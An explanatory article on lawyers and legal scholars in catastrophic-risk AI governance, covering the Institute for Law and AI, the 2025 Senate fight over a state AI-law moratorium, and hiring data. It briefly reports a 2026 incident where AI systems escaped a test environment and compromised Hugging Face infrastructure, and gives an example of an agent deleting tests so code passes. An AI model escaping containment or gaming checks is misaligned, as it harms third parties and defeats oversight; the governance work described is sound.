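# Lawyers and legal scholars in the governance of catastrophic AI risk

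## Catastrophic-risk AI governance and the case for bringing in lawyers

AI governance means the laws, institutions and company practices that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Part of it deals with catastrophic risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes mass casualties, billions of dollars in damage, or a loss of human control over the systems. The study of such risks grew largely out of computer science, philosophy and ethics. Since about 2019 a small number of lawyers and law professors have joined in, and some have drafted bills, gone to court against AI companies or helped to write European rules.

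Eight legal scholars published a research agenda, *Open Questions in Law and AI Safety*, in March 2024 on Lawfare, a site about law and national security (Arbel, Copus and colleagues, 2024). They worry about "large-scale harm to human life, limb, and freedom" through paths that include bioterrorism, cyberattacks, warfare, mass surveillance and totalitarianism. Someone might misuse a model to plan the release of a virus, a system that runs part of a power grid might fail, or a system might pursue a goal its designers never intended. The scholars acknowledge that how likely these harms are, and how soon they might come, is disputed.

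An incident in July 2026 illustrates the work that follows from such worries. During an internal cybersecurity test, AI systems at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, escaped their test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The damage fell far short of a catastrophe. OpenAI disclosed the incident to the public and to the AI Office, the European Union's regulator for AI. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), examines how far European law obliges a company to make such a report. In August, LawAI also co-hosted a public discussion of recent escapes of this kind, with a member of the US Congress as keynote speaker (LawAI 2026).

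*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of public writing on hiring, says policy and governance work includes legal research, technical research that policymakers can use, lobbying, and writing internal policies at companies that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time). The employers include nonprofits, governments and those companies.

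### Corporate AI governance

Far more lawyers encounter the phrase "AI governance" in work for organizations that use AI. A bank or retailer that buys AI software, for example, has to comply with privacy and discrimination law, negotiate with suppliers and decide what its staff may do with the tools. The *Professionalizing Organizational AI Governance Report* from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) uses the term for the internal guidelines and practices an organization follows to develop or use AI responsibly. This kind of governance has become a large part of the IAPP's business. On 5 March 2024, six days before the Lawfare agenda came out, IAPP (2024) launched an exam for a certificate called Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional.

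*AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (Sentinella, Fuelle and colleagues, 2025) draws on 671 survey responses that the IAPP collected from 45 countries and territories in spring 2024. Of the organizations in the sample, 77% were working on AI governance. Legal and compliance departments had primary responsibility for it in 22% of cases, and privacy departments in another 22%. The IAPP is a privacy association and probably hears from privacy staff more than from anyone else, so the survey may overstate the privacy departments' share. Only 10 of the 671 respondents expected to need no more staff in the following year. About half of all respondents named poor understanding of the technology as an obstacle.

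A company lawyer reading the news from Hugging Face would have asked whether the intruders reached any of her company's data and what the supplier's contract promised. These are sensible questions, but answering them does little to prevent the next escape. The *AI Safety Law-a-thon*, a 2025 event that paired each lawyer with a technical researcher, was organized on the suspicion that law firms handling AI deals focus on contract terms and intellectual property and seldom consider whether the system itself might misbehave. That is one insider's impression, not a measured finding, but it fits the way firms earn money, since clients pay for advice on their own exposure and a catastrophe would mostly harm people who aren't clients of any firm.

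### The terms

Most of the relevant legal ideas come from tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation. Suppose a company releases a model and an intruder uses it to shut down a hospital's computers.

Negligence is liability for harm that results from a failure to take reasonable care. The hospital wins if it can prove that the company skipped tests that a careful developer would have run, and that those tests would have prevented the harm. Under strict liability, the company would have to pay however careful it had been. Punitive damages are money that a court awards beyond the victim's loss, to punish or deter. If a court found that the company had known of the flaw and hidden it, the court might award the hospital $10 million for its losses and another $50 million in punitive damages.

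All of these operate after harm. Lawyers call this ex-post regulation, and the hospital's lawsuit is an example. Ex-ante rules apply beforehand, such as a statute that forbids the release of a model until an outside body has tested it. Much of the disagreement among lawyers in this field is about the balance between the two. Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the company, which knows its own system best, and punishes only bad outcomes. But it depends on the company being able to pay, and a disaster on the scale that worries these scholars could cost more than any company owns. Ex-ante rules avoid that problem, but they require someone in government to decide which precautions work for a technology that its own makers do not fully understand.

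In the United States, another question is who gets to make the rules. Federal law can displace state law on the same subject, which is called preemption. If Congress set national testing standards and barred states from adding to them, a stricter California statute would lose its force, however carefully it was drafted.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Legislators often use it to decide which models a law covers, so a statute for models trained with more than 10^26 operations would exclude one trained with 10^25. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. For example, an agent asked to arrange a business trip might compare flights, pay for one and write to the hotel. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals and respect the limits that its designers or society intend. An agent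 is misaligned in a small way if it is told to make a program pass its tests and deletes the tests instead.

That last definition is not the only one in use. In *What lawyers can do for AI safety*, the lawyer Radzaj (2026) collected six definitions of alignment from researchers and companies and found that they differ. The researcher Richard Ngo refers to goals that match human values or interests, while Nate Soares, another researcher, refers to directing a powerful system towards a specific goal. A system that faithfully served a terrorist would be aligned by Soares's definition but misaligned by Ngo's. Researchers can manage with several definitions because they can usually tell from context which one a colleague means. If a legislator wrote "aligned" into a statute without choosing a definition, a judge would have to choose one.

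### What lawyers say their training offers

Arbel and colleagues make the more theoretical case. Writing after a workshop of more than 20 legal scholars, policy experts and AI safety specialists, they mainly argue that lawyers already know the alignment problem as the principal-agent problem, which arises whenever one party acts for another and has interests or information of its own. For example, a stockbroker who earns a commission on every trade has a reason to trade too often. Because no contract can foresee every situation, lawyers also use tools such as duties of loyalty, audits, disclosure, dismissal and liability to control such agents. AI developers face a similar problem, since nobody can write down in advance everything a system should and should not do.

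The comparison is good but limited. A stockbroker behaves partly because he fears losing his money, license or liberty, and an AI system has nothing similar for a court to take away. Without some substitute for that fear, a fair amount of the legal apparatus does not carry over. The questions Arbel and colleagues leave open include what the literature on principals, agents and incomplete contracts implies for alignment, and how to audit systems that may be inscrutable and perhaps deceitful.

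The eight scholars make a stronger case on incentives. An AI company that delays a product for extra safety tests bears all the losses from the delay, while everyone benefits, including rivals who did not wait. Economists call this a collective action problem and can identify it without lawyers. Lawyers become useful when someone proposes that the companies agree to slow down together, because competitors who agree to hold back a product may be breaking antitrust law. The scholars' list of questions includes whether such agreements would violate antitrust law and how the law could encourage them without giving up its other aims.

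The scholars add that lawyers learn to design rules for complex systems whose behavior is hard to predict, and that they know the legal tools for acting both before and after harm occurs. This argument has some merit, but the lawyers who write rules for medicines work beside pharmacologists and can learn from a long record of past harms, while the record for advanced AI is much shorter. The scholars respond to the worry about technical knowledge by saying that lawyers "of all stripes" can contribute, and they refer colleagues who need technical resources, including computing power, to the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that hosted the workshop. They do not say which legal tasks need that help.

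Martin Radzaj, a barrister with more than ten years in litigation and human rights, argues from practice, writing for an online forum where many people who work on AI risk exchange ideas. He says court work trains people to look for ambiguity, test evidence, get through long and complicated material, and prepare a case knowing that an equally prepared opponent will look for every error. He thinks someone with those habits can find the existing rules that need changing, draft new ones, and design the monitoring and evidence-gathering without which rules are hard to enforce. He is also considering whether courtroom methods could improve model evaluations, the tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. For instance, lawyers might cross-examine a model, or evaluators might adopt standards of proof. He lists this idea among his current work but reports no results yet.

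Radzaj's boldest claim is that the bottleneck is political will, not research, and that lawyers have access to legislators, judges and the media. That access varies a great deal within the profession. A barrister talks to judges all the time, but about his client's case, and he may not lobby them about anything else. A former legislative counsel knows how a bill moves through committee, which most litigators do not. Radzaj also says that as a newcomer he struggled with the amount of information and with working out which of it mattered. The list of issues he offers other lawyers runs from biological and nuclear weapons to copyright, labor rights and the flood of machine-written court papers, so a lawyer could follow his advice for years and never work on catastrophic risk.

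Lawyers wrote both texts to bring more lawyers into the field, and neither includes an example of legal training changing an outcome. Their claims need checking against what particular lawyers have done.

### Whether employers ask for legal skills

Hiring data offer a rough first check, and most of the public data come from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and runs a job board for work on the problems it considers most pressing. Its *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025) reports that the board carried an average of 63 AI-related roles a month in 2023 and 105 in 2024. The staff decide which jobs to list, and they warn that because 80,000 Hours is a nonprofit, they may know more about vacancies at other nonprofits than at companies and governments.

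*What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026), written by a fellow in an AI safety field-building program, provides the figure that bears directly on lawyers. It uses records from the 80,000 Hours job board for AI safety and security jobs from March 2023 to March 2026, and counts the skills that 80,000 Hours attached to each job.

| Skill tag | Postings | Share of 3,654 |
|---|---|---|
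| Research | 1,571 | 43% |
| Policy | 890 | 24.4% |
| Information security | 683 | 18.7% |
| Legal | 44 | 1.2% |
| Finance | 43 | 1.2% |

That is little more than one legal posting a month. The author concludes that legal skills are "not in very high demand" and that the field probably does not need to attract people from law. Radzaj tells his readers nearly the opposite. By comparison, law firms in the United States posted 45,300 lawyer jobs in 2025, according to *Data reveals which legal roles are in highest demand*, an analysis by the staffing firm Robert Half.

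The count of 44 legal postings measures demand for legal skill as a main requirement, because the tags record only the main skills for each job. A policy post that would suit a lawyer very well is tagged only "policy". Of the 44 postings, 27 also had the policy tag, 25 had the research tag, 19 had both and 11 had neither. A lawyer who can do policy research can also compete for a good part of the 890 policy jobs, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, by the same author, notes that some government posts require a law or policy degree.

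Surveys of employers suggest the same. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reports that people with policy experience are among the hardest to find, that one to three years of it is plenty, and that legal work counts towards it. MATS Research, which runs a fellowship for AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. For governance roles, interviewees described a shortage of people who know from the inside which government agencies exist, what regulatory mechanisms there are, and how officials make policy. Lawyers with government experience would fit that description, but legal training does not appear among the gaps, and only a few of the interviews concerned governance. None of this research was designed to measure demand for lawyers. The review of hiring in the field found "close to zero information"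 in public about what governance organizations need.

Job boards would miss many of these lawyers, because several routes into the field don't involve a vacancy. Some lawyers founded a research institute. Law professors kept their posts but changed what they wrote and taught, and one or two published proposals that legislators took up. Litigators entered through lawsuits against AI companies, and other lawyers through public office, where they draft or apply the rules. Another route starts in a company's legal department. Katalina Hernandez, whose background is in data privacy and compliance at multinationals and startups, now calls herself an AI safety lawyer and says on her own page that she is still trying to make AI safety law a field of legal practice.

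## The Institute for Law and AI: from a student project to a research institute

The founders of what is now the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) started out in a group at Harvard Law School devoted to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out where money and working time do the most good. In August 2020 the four founders announced the organization as the Legal Priorities Project, which would apply the same question to legal scholarship. Its leader was Christoph Winter, who taught law at ITAM, a university in Mexico City, and also had a post at Harvard. His co-founders were Cullen O'Keefe, then at OpenAI, Eric Martínez of MIT and Jonas Schuett of Goethe University Frankfurt.

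Accounts of the founding give three different years because they refer to different events. When the founders launched the Legal Priorities Project, they traced the idea to the Harvard group in the autumn of 2018. LawAI's *Practical legal analysis for AI policy*, the institute's self-description, starts in 2019, when Winter and Martínez met at the law school and began the work. The public announcement followed in 2020, the founding year given in *Institute for Law and AI*, an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, a site for effective altruists. The project was renamed the Institute for Law and AI between late November 2023 and early February 2024.

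### Why the project dropped pandemics and institutional design

At first the founders planned to work on AI, synthetic biology, extreme climate change and the design of institutions. They chose these subjects because of longtermism, the view that protecting people who will live far in the future should be a priority.

Winter explained the approach in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Christoph Winter on the Legal Priorities Project* (2021). He and Martínez had asked law professors how well their legal systems protect, and ought to protect, people who will live more than a hundred years from now. The professors put current protection at roughly a third of the proper level. Winter wondered whether courts might be a better route than legislatures, since future people cannot vote and have no lobby. He also complained that people debate rules for a new technology without first checking what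 existing law requires. In some countries, for example, a court may punish a man for setting fire to an empty house because he took the risk that someone was inside. Winter thought that building very powerful AI without proper care might already be that kind of offense.

The project was still small in 2022, with about six full-time-equivalent staff and $1.1 million in spending. One researcher, Laurens Prins, surveyed biosecurity experts on which legal measures against pandemics looked most promising. The team also ran a writing competition on how government cost-benefit analysis should treat catastrophes.

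In the spring of 2023 the Legal Priorities Project published its reasons for shifting its work towards AI. The staff now expected transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did, much sooner than they had a few years before. ChatGPT had made officials and law professors take the subject seriously. Researchers had also begun to agree on useful measures, such as safety evaluations and controls on computing hardware, so lawyers had something specific to work on. The staff also began to focus more on American law because they thought a US company would probably build such a system first.

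Some of the reasons were pragmatic. The staff thought they had already made much of the case for protecting future generations in general and expected each further paper to add less. Academics and policymakers had also grown wary of longtermism after the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a prominent donor to effective altruism.

The institute's current website omits FTX and the falling returns. It mentions only a growing conviction that AI was the most important legal challenge of the time and that rigorous legal research on it was scarce. The 2023 version is more believable because it includes less flattering motives. It does not give a decline in the danger of pandemics as a reason. The staff moved to AI because their forecast for it and the audience for their older work had both changed, so anyone who doubts the forecast has less reason to approve of the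 move.

### Staff, money and fellows

According to LawAI's *Annual Report 2025*, the staff grew from 20 to 28 that year and spending reached $5.1 million, about 71% of it on staff. That total was more than four times the 2022 budget. One team works on US law, and another works on European law and advises the European AI Office. A team called Legal Frontiers works on longer-range ideas, such as AI agents that obey the law. The institute also drafts model legislation, reviews bills for state and federal legislatures, and comments on which AI models a law should cover.

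The institute received 6,089 applications for its paid research fellowships for law students, academics and professionals in 2025, against 638 in 2024, an increase it describes as 9.5 times. Elsewhere in the same report, it gives 4,971 applications for the summer fellowship, "a 6.8x increase over the previous year". Dividing 4,971 by 6.8 gives about 731 applications for 2024, more than the 638 it reports for all its fellowships that year.

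The institute doesn't explain its figures, but the staff most likely calculated growth in two ways. If 638 people applied in 2024, then 4,971 is 7.8 times as many, but the increase, 4,333, is 6.8 times the 2024 total. The 9.5 is the ratio of all 2025 applications to the 2024 total. The other 1,118 applications in 2025 were probably for the first winter fellowship, which began in early 2026.

The annual report doesn't include the number of fellows admitted, so the acceptance rate is unknown. The closest figures are older and come from the Legal Priorities Project, which admitted 35 of 473 applicants to a one-week summer institute in 2022 and planned to take five to ten research fellows the following summer. Application numbers are also a poor measure of quality, especially now that a chatbot can help someone write an application in minutes.

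The fellows work with a mentor on a research project and spend a week together in Washington or Cambridge, England. The institute says alumni have gone to the European AI Office, the UK's AI institute, leading AI companies, universities and think tanks. It gives numbers only for the European AI Office, where two former research scholars (staff, not fellows) started in 2025, two more accepted offers for 2026, and one former summer fellow was due to join them. Five recruits from one small institute is a fair number for an office that enforces a new and technical law.

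The annual report profiles three alumni, two of whom stayed on at LawAI. Madalina Nicolai worked in Brussels, in public affairs and then for a semiconductor manufacturer, before joining as a researcher on European law. Henry Thompson, an economist, is now an assistant professor at the University of Mississippi.

Alexandra Jumper also stayed on, becoming a research scholar after a summer fellowship on LawAI's US track. She has since co-written a report on how the government could bring in technical experts quickly during a national security crisis involving AI. Jumper studied at Harvard College, taught English in Brazil on a Fulbright grant, and then attended Harvard Law School, where she worked on the law review and in the human rights clinic. She clerked for two judges in Washington, one on a trial court and the other on the federal appeals court. A clerk researches the law for a judge and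 helps draft opinions, and so sees which arguments hold up in court. Jumper also practiced at Boies Schiller Flexner, a firm known for litigation, and served as an attorney adviser in the State Department office that advises on international law.

Her profile lists no technical training, but she had worked inside the courts and a federal department, which is close to the experience governance employers told MATS Research they lacked. Her résumé, which includes an appellate clerkship and work at the State Department, is unusually strong, so her route into the field isn't typical for law graduates.

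The institute also holds events, which drew more than 200 participants in 2025. At a five-day gathering in Virginia, law students and academics discussed liability, insurance and export controls, and heard from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In Cambridge, a four-day forum covered European law and a two-day workshop covered law-following AI. The feedback published in the institute's annual report is very positive, as is usual in such reports.

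### The fight over a federal moratorium

By mid-2025 state legislators had proposed more than 1,000 AI bills in six months, according to Ben Rossen, a lawyer at OpenAI, in IAPP's *How proposed AI enforcement moratorium cuts into US state-level powers*. He thought that different rules for frontier models in each state would be "really damaging". Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) reported that Microsoft, Meta and White House technology advisers wanted Congress to stop the states. In May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years.

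A budget bill offered the sponsors an easier route through the Senate. Most legislation needs 60 of the 100 votes there, because a minority can otherwise prolong debate and prevent a final vote, a tactic called the filibuster. Under a 1974 law, certain budget bills can pass with a simple majority through a procedure called budget reconciliation.

The Senate's Byrd Rule, named after Senator Robert Byrd, is meant to stop majorities from adding non-budget policies to a reconciliation bill. Every provision has to change federal spending or revenue, and that change can't be merely incidental to another purpose. A provision that fails this test is still allowed if it is a necessary term or condition of one that passes. For example, a grant for bridges can require states to spend the money on bridges. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on procedure, hears arguments from both parties and says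 which provisions break the rule. Senators normally accept her advice, and overturning a ruling on appeal takes 60 votes.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor affiliated with the institute, argued against the House version in *The House Reconciliation Bill's AI Preemption Clearly Violates the Byrd Rule* (2025). The House had attached the ten-year ban to $500 million for updating the Commerce Department's own computer systems, and Weil thought nobody could seriously call the ban a necessary condition of that spending. He compared the ban with two provisions that the parliamentarian had rejected in 2021, a higher minimum wage and legal status for some undocumented immigrants. Both would have affected the federal budget much more directly.

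The argument was strong, though others had made it first. On 16 May, before the House voted, a former Justice Department lawyer predicted trouble under the Byrd Rule in The Markup's *Congress moves to cut off states AI regulations* (2025).

Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, then rewrote the provision as part of BEAD, the federal program that pays states to extend broadband internet. The bill would add $500 million to the program, and a state that wanted a share would have to stop enforcing its AI laws. The parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, ruled that this satisfied the Byrd Rule. Inside Global Tech's *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025) described the ruling as a surprise. It took away the opponents' simplest argument, though it didn't prove Weil wrong, because he had written about the House text.

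#### What the institute found in the new text

In *The AI Moratorium* (2025), Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at LawAI, and Mackenzie Arnold, its director of US policy, went through Cruz's draft clause by clause. They pointed out that BEAD had already promised states $42.45 billion. One clause, which amended the program's rules on taking money back, covered all the "grant funds" of a state that broke the moratorium, without limiting them to the new $500 million.

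If a state already due $1 billion accepted $10 million more, and its attorney general later sued a company under a state chatbot law, the Commerce Department could take back the whole $1.01 billion. Across the program, about $85 in existing grants was at risk for every $1 of new money. A state that refused the new money could still become subject to the moratorium if the department withdrew some of its existing grant for another reason, such as wasteful spending, and then awarded that money again.

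The drafters changed the clause within days, apparently because the parliamentarian had asked them to. LawAI's *The AI moratorium* explained that a state that refused the new money would now clearly keep its old money and its AI laws, but a state that accepted even a small share would still put everything at risk. New York and California could afford to refuse, while poorer and more rural states might well accept.

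Bullock and Arnold also asked who could enforce the moratorium. Its supporters described it as a condition on a grant, which the Commerce Department would police. But the text flatly prohibited enforcing state AI laws and didn't mention the department. Courts had let private companies sue under similar wording in the Airline Deregulation Act, and Bullock and Arnold cited a 1992 Supreme Court case involving Trans World Airlines. An AI company could probably have sued on the same basis to block a state's law.

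In a memo of 26 June, *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, Arnold and Bullock (2025) recast these findings as objections under the Byrd Rule. The broadband objection was that the condition applied to all $42.45 billion, when the bill was supposed to attach it to $500 million. They acknowledged that the parliamentarian might already have noticed this. The objection about private lawsuits is cleverer. The moratorium could stay in a budget bill only as a necessary term of a grant, which is an arrangement between the department and a state. An AI company's right to sue that state, perhaps years after the money arrived, is hard to describe as a term of the grant.

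Arnold and Bullock proposed a fix for each problem. Congress could limit the penalty to the new money and make losing that money the only means of enforcement. If Cruz had accepted both changes, the moratorium would have been weaker but procedurally safer. The memo was therefore useful to the moratorium's supporters as well as its opponents, which counts in its favor as legal analysis.

#### The vote, and how much credit LawAI can claim

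Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican who had opposed the moratorium, agreed with Cruz to shorten it to five years and exempt some state laws, including those on children's online safety. She then abandoned the deal and joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate adopted the amendment by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025. Democrats celebrated the result in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

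The outcome was less settled than the margin suggests. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien) quotes the head of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, who said that only hours earlier the moratorium had looked as if it might survive. Once the compromise fell apart, few senators had reason to defend it publicly.

In its annual report, LawAI claims that its staff briefed congressional aides, that its memos circulated widely, and that in June it became the "go-to advisor" on broadband funding, procedure and the risk of lawsuits. Some of that is probably true. But accounts of the vote from outside the institute stress other forces:

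- Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reported that Republican senators valued their own states' AI laws and worried about losing popular internet grants.
- Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* counted 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors among the opponents, along with legislators from all 50 states.
- *Senate drops plan to ban state AI laws* attributed Blackburn's reversal mainly to a day of fury from the populist right, led by Steve Bannon and Mike Davis.

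Blackburn's own explanation, quoted by the Center for American Progress, was unrelated to the Byrd Rule. She said technology companies could go on exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives".

The institute's best claim concerns broadband money, since Axios lists it among the reasons and LawAI had worked out exactly how much a state could lose. Yet the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, also found that the revised text probably reached the whole program. Stephanie Weiner, a former chief counsel of the agency that runs BEAD, described the choice facing states in *Senate May Force States to Choose Between AI Oversight and Universal Broadband* (2025), published a day after the LawAI memo. A document on the Senate Commerce Committee's website warned of the same power to claw back funds. According to the trade outlet Broadband Breakfast, Cruz's side answered that the pause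 was voluntary because a state could decline the new $500 million. This described the amended text fairly but left out what a state risked by accepting the money.

LawAI was one of several groups making the broadband argument, and probably one of the more careful. It would be hard to show that any senator voted differently because of its work. The most specific effect it could plausibly claim is the change to the clawback clause, which came within days of its first commentary, but LawAI itself credits the parliamentarian with that change.

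### Preemption after the vote

Having lost in the Senate, supporters of preemption turned to the president. In November 2025 a draft executive order leaked, and LawAI published a commentary on it. The draft called for an AI Litigation Task Force at the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. The institute doubted that these challenges would have good legal grounds, and it also objected to the plan to withhold federal grants from states with AI laws.

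The order Trump signed in December revived much of the old bargain without a vote in Congress. States with AI laws that the administration considers "onerous" may lose broadband money left over after they pay to build networks. The telecom consultancy JSI gave 11 March 2026 as the Commerce Department's deadline to specify the conditions. Experts quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Uncertain Reactions to the Executive Order on AI and BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (2025) thought the link between the grants and AI laws could raise legal issues, though it was unclear whether states would sue. The obvious problem is that Congress normally decides what conditions to attach to federal money, and the Senate had just refused, almost unanimously, to attach this one.

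Bullock warned at the time that the order might discourage states from legislating even if it was legally weak. His warning seems to have been right. In April 2026, Broadband Breakfast's *Missouri Lawmakers Fear AI Bill Could Jeopardize Non-Deployment Funds* (2026) relayed a report that some Missouri legislators were hesitating over an AI bill because the state might lose $900 million in leftover funds. One analyst estimates that such funds make up more than $22 billion of the program.

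The task force has also had a success. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) recounts how Elon Musk's company X.AI sued Colorado on 9 April over the state's AI Act. The Justice Department joined the case against the state two weeks later. Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and three days later the court blocked enforcement completely. By June, state lawmakers had advanced a narrower replacement, which the governor was expected to sign. Because Colorado gave way so quickly, the episode doesn't settle whether LawAI's doubts about the task force's legal grounds were justified. But it suggests that the institute's analysis, even if sound, was a poor guide to how much the task force could achieve.

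As of late June 2026, preemption was advancing through lawsuits and the threat of lost grants, without a general federal statute. Bullock has proposed a slower compromise, in which Congress would preempt narrow categories of state law one at a time and replace them with real federal rules. Andy Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, also thinks compromise is necessary but doubts it will be enough.

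### Who pays for the research

A more basic worry about LawAI's funding is that donors close to effective altruism decide which questions its lawyers ask. Most of the evidence comes from the institute's own documents.

The project's first two rounds of funding came from Ben Delo, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, on the advice of Effective Giving, an organization that guides wealthy donors. By the end of 2022 it had applied for 14 grants, of which ten had been approved in full and three in part, with one pending. Few research groups do so well, and the most likely reason for its success is that the applicants and the funders already agreed about what mattered. In 2023 the project acknowledged that it had relied mainly on large grantmakers in the effective altruism community and said it wanted to avoid depending on a handful of them.

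That August, Open Philanthropy, another funder with roots in the movement, recommended $75,000 for the summer fellowship. The money was for work on law and "risks from advanced AI", according to the grant description reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Legal Priorities Project — Law & AI Summer Research Fellowship*.

Hiring may matter more than any instruction from a donor. In 2022 the project advertised for senior researchers, received 79 applications and hired one person. The staff said their main bottleneck was a shortage of senior legal scholars already familiar with longtermism or existential risk. Looking for that familiarity is understandable in a small organization with a particular mission, but it made the project less likely to hire people who might have challenged the mission. Two of the five directors at the time also worked at OpenAI, so the project had ties to an AI company as well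 as to philanthropists.

LawAI addresses concerns about its independence in general terms. It describes itself as independent and nonpartisan, says it works with people across political lines, and reports support from a diverse group of foundations and individuals. It presents donations as a way to stay free of commercial and political influence. That reasonably answers someone who suspects a technology company or political party of steering the work, but not someone worried about the donors themselves. The 2025 annual report doesn't name the donors or say what share of the funding each provides, and a list would reassure a skeptic more than another statement of values.

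LawAI's published work is more varied than the criticism suggests. LawAI was on the same side of the moratorium debate as 17 Republican governors, who were very unlikely to be following effective altruist donors. An essay on its website about using AI to automate regulatory compliance has two authors, one who generally favors substantial regulation and one who prefers a hands-off approach for now.

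The influence is easier to see in the starting assumptions. *Radical Optionality*, a 2026 essay by Winter and Bullock, argues that governments should avoid overregulating for now while quickly building up the institutions, information and legal powers they might need later. The argument depends on a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years, which Winter and Bullock say is beyond the paper's scope to justify. Many people who have never taken a grant from effective altruists would accept that assumption today. Still, this belief led the project to give up its other subjects, and a funder like Open Philanthropy was paying people to work on it. Readers who reject it will find the legal reasoning competent but the agenda irrelevant.

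### What the lawyers did and where they needed engineers

The moratorium work required legal knowledge but no engineering. Bullock and Arnold had to notice that an amendment to the rules on taking money back was broader than the condition it was meant to enforce, and to know how courts had read similar words in a law about airlines. An AI researcher could have missed both points. Winter had complained in 2021 that people skip the question of what the law already says, and Bullock and Arnold answered that question under a tight deadline.

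The institute also proposes rules of its own. The essay on automated compliance includes a draft clause for a hypothetical law against exporting AI models with certain dangerous capabilities. The law would take effect only after the Secretary of Commerce found that a software tool could tell which models it covered. The tool could wrongly flag harmless models no more than 1% of the time, miss dangerous ones no more than 1% of the time, and cost no more than $10,000 per check.

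The paper itself notes a legal weakness in the clause. Nothing forces the Secretary to make a finding, so an administration that disliked the law could delay the finding indefinitely. The technical difficulty is at least as serious. Measuring a 1% error rate requires a large set of models whose dangerous capabilities are already known, and legal training doesn't help anyone build one. Engineers would also have to judge whether a developer could disguise a model to get past the tool.

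The project had met the same limit in its earlier work on pandemics, when Prins relied on biosecurity experts to rank the risks before he could recommend legal measures. Similarly, at the August 2026 event on escaped AI agents, a manager from Hugging Face explained the technical side of the breaches before Arnold argued for mandatory incident reports and a power to investigate.

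## Law professors and the teaching of AI safety law

LawAI can hire researchers to work on AI, but law professors choose their own subjects, and their careers depend on getting journals to publish their work. Around the end of 2023, three professors who had formed a consortium after a workshop on AI safety and legal scholarship tried to make publication easier. Yonathan Arbel of the University of Alabama, Peter Salib of the University of Houston and Kevin Frazier, then at St. Thomas University, sought a grant through Manifund, a site on which selected people direct donors' money to projects they favor.

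The money would have covered flights and hotels for a symposium at a leading law review. The journal would have called for papers on AI safety, published the ones it selected and brought the authors together. If no leading journal was interested, the three could have spent the money on something else, such as a prize competition, as long as it reduced existential risk from AI by making the subject more prominent in law.

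Dan Hendrycks, who heads the Center for AI Safety, backed the request and wrote that a symposium would "greatly increase AI safety's prestige within legal academia". He declared no conflicts of interest, though Salib is now the center's law and policy advisor. Manifund's staff apologized that they couldn't pay the grant because other year-end grants had used up the money.

American legal academia depends on prestige to an unusual degree, which helps explain why a charity would spend money on it. Students edit most law reviews and choose the articles, usually without sending them to outside experts. A professor can submit one manuscript to dozens of journals at once, then use an offer from one to press a more prestigious one for a quick decision. Committees that hire professors or grant tenure look closely at where a candidate has published. Salib and Frazier were both assistant professors,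 a rank that normally comes before tenure. For someone in that position, spending a year on an article about rogue AI is risky because the student editors may find it strange. A symposium reduces the risk, since the journal has already announced that it wants such papers.

Student law review editors can check whether a footnote supports a sentence, but few can tell whether a claim about machine learning is right, so authors have to find technical criticism elsewhere.

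### Whether colleagues were receptive

According to the grant request, the main way the plan could fail was that journals would not be interested. The Legal Priorities Project's survey on future generations, which Christoph Winter had described in his 2021 interview, already provided some evidence of what legal academics thought. Harris's *Paper summary* gives the main finding as a general belief that future generations deserve more protection than they get.

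This is weaker support for a new field than it looks, because agreeing in a questionnaire that the law should do more for future people takes a professor much less effort than spending a year writing about them. The respondents also seem to have had environmental law in mind. *Protecting Future Generations*, the review published by the Environmental Law Institute, discusses climate change at length and reports that many of the academics thought environmental law in particular could influence the long-term future. A professor who believes that can point to lawsuits over emissions and decades of statutes without holding any view about AI.

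The founders of the Legal Priorities Project had also built their organization on the idea they were testing. Lawyers were debating it publicly by August 2022, when Verfassungsblog's *Is Legal Longtermism Common Sense?* (2022) appeared in a series on longtermism and the law. The general idea probably had a sympathetic audience, but the consortium still had to show that legal scholars could say something useful about AI.

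### The professors and their first articles

Arbel came from private law, the rules on contracts, property and injuries that govern dealings between individuals. He has a Harvard doctorate in law and economics and clerked at the Supreme Court of Israel. Silicon Flatirons' *Yonathan Arbel* describes his work on private law and technology. His first major article on AI safety law, *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, written with Matthew Tokson and Albert Lin, argues for regulating AI systems themselves as well as their separate uses. If an employment regulator oversees hiring software and a health regulator oversees diagnostic software, neither is responsible for the general model that both products may run on. Arbel now leads the University of Alabama School of Law's *AI Legal Studies* program, which focuses on AI safety.

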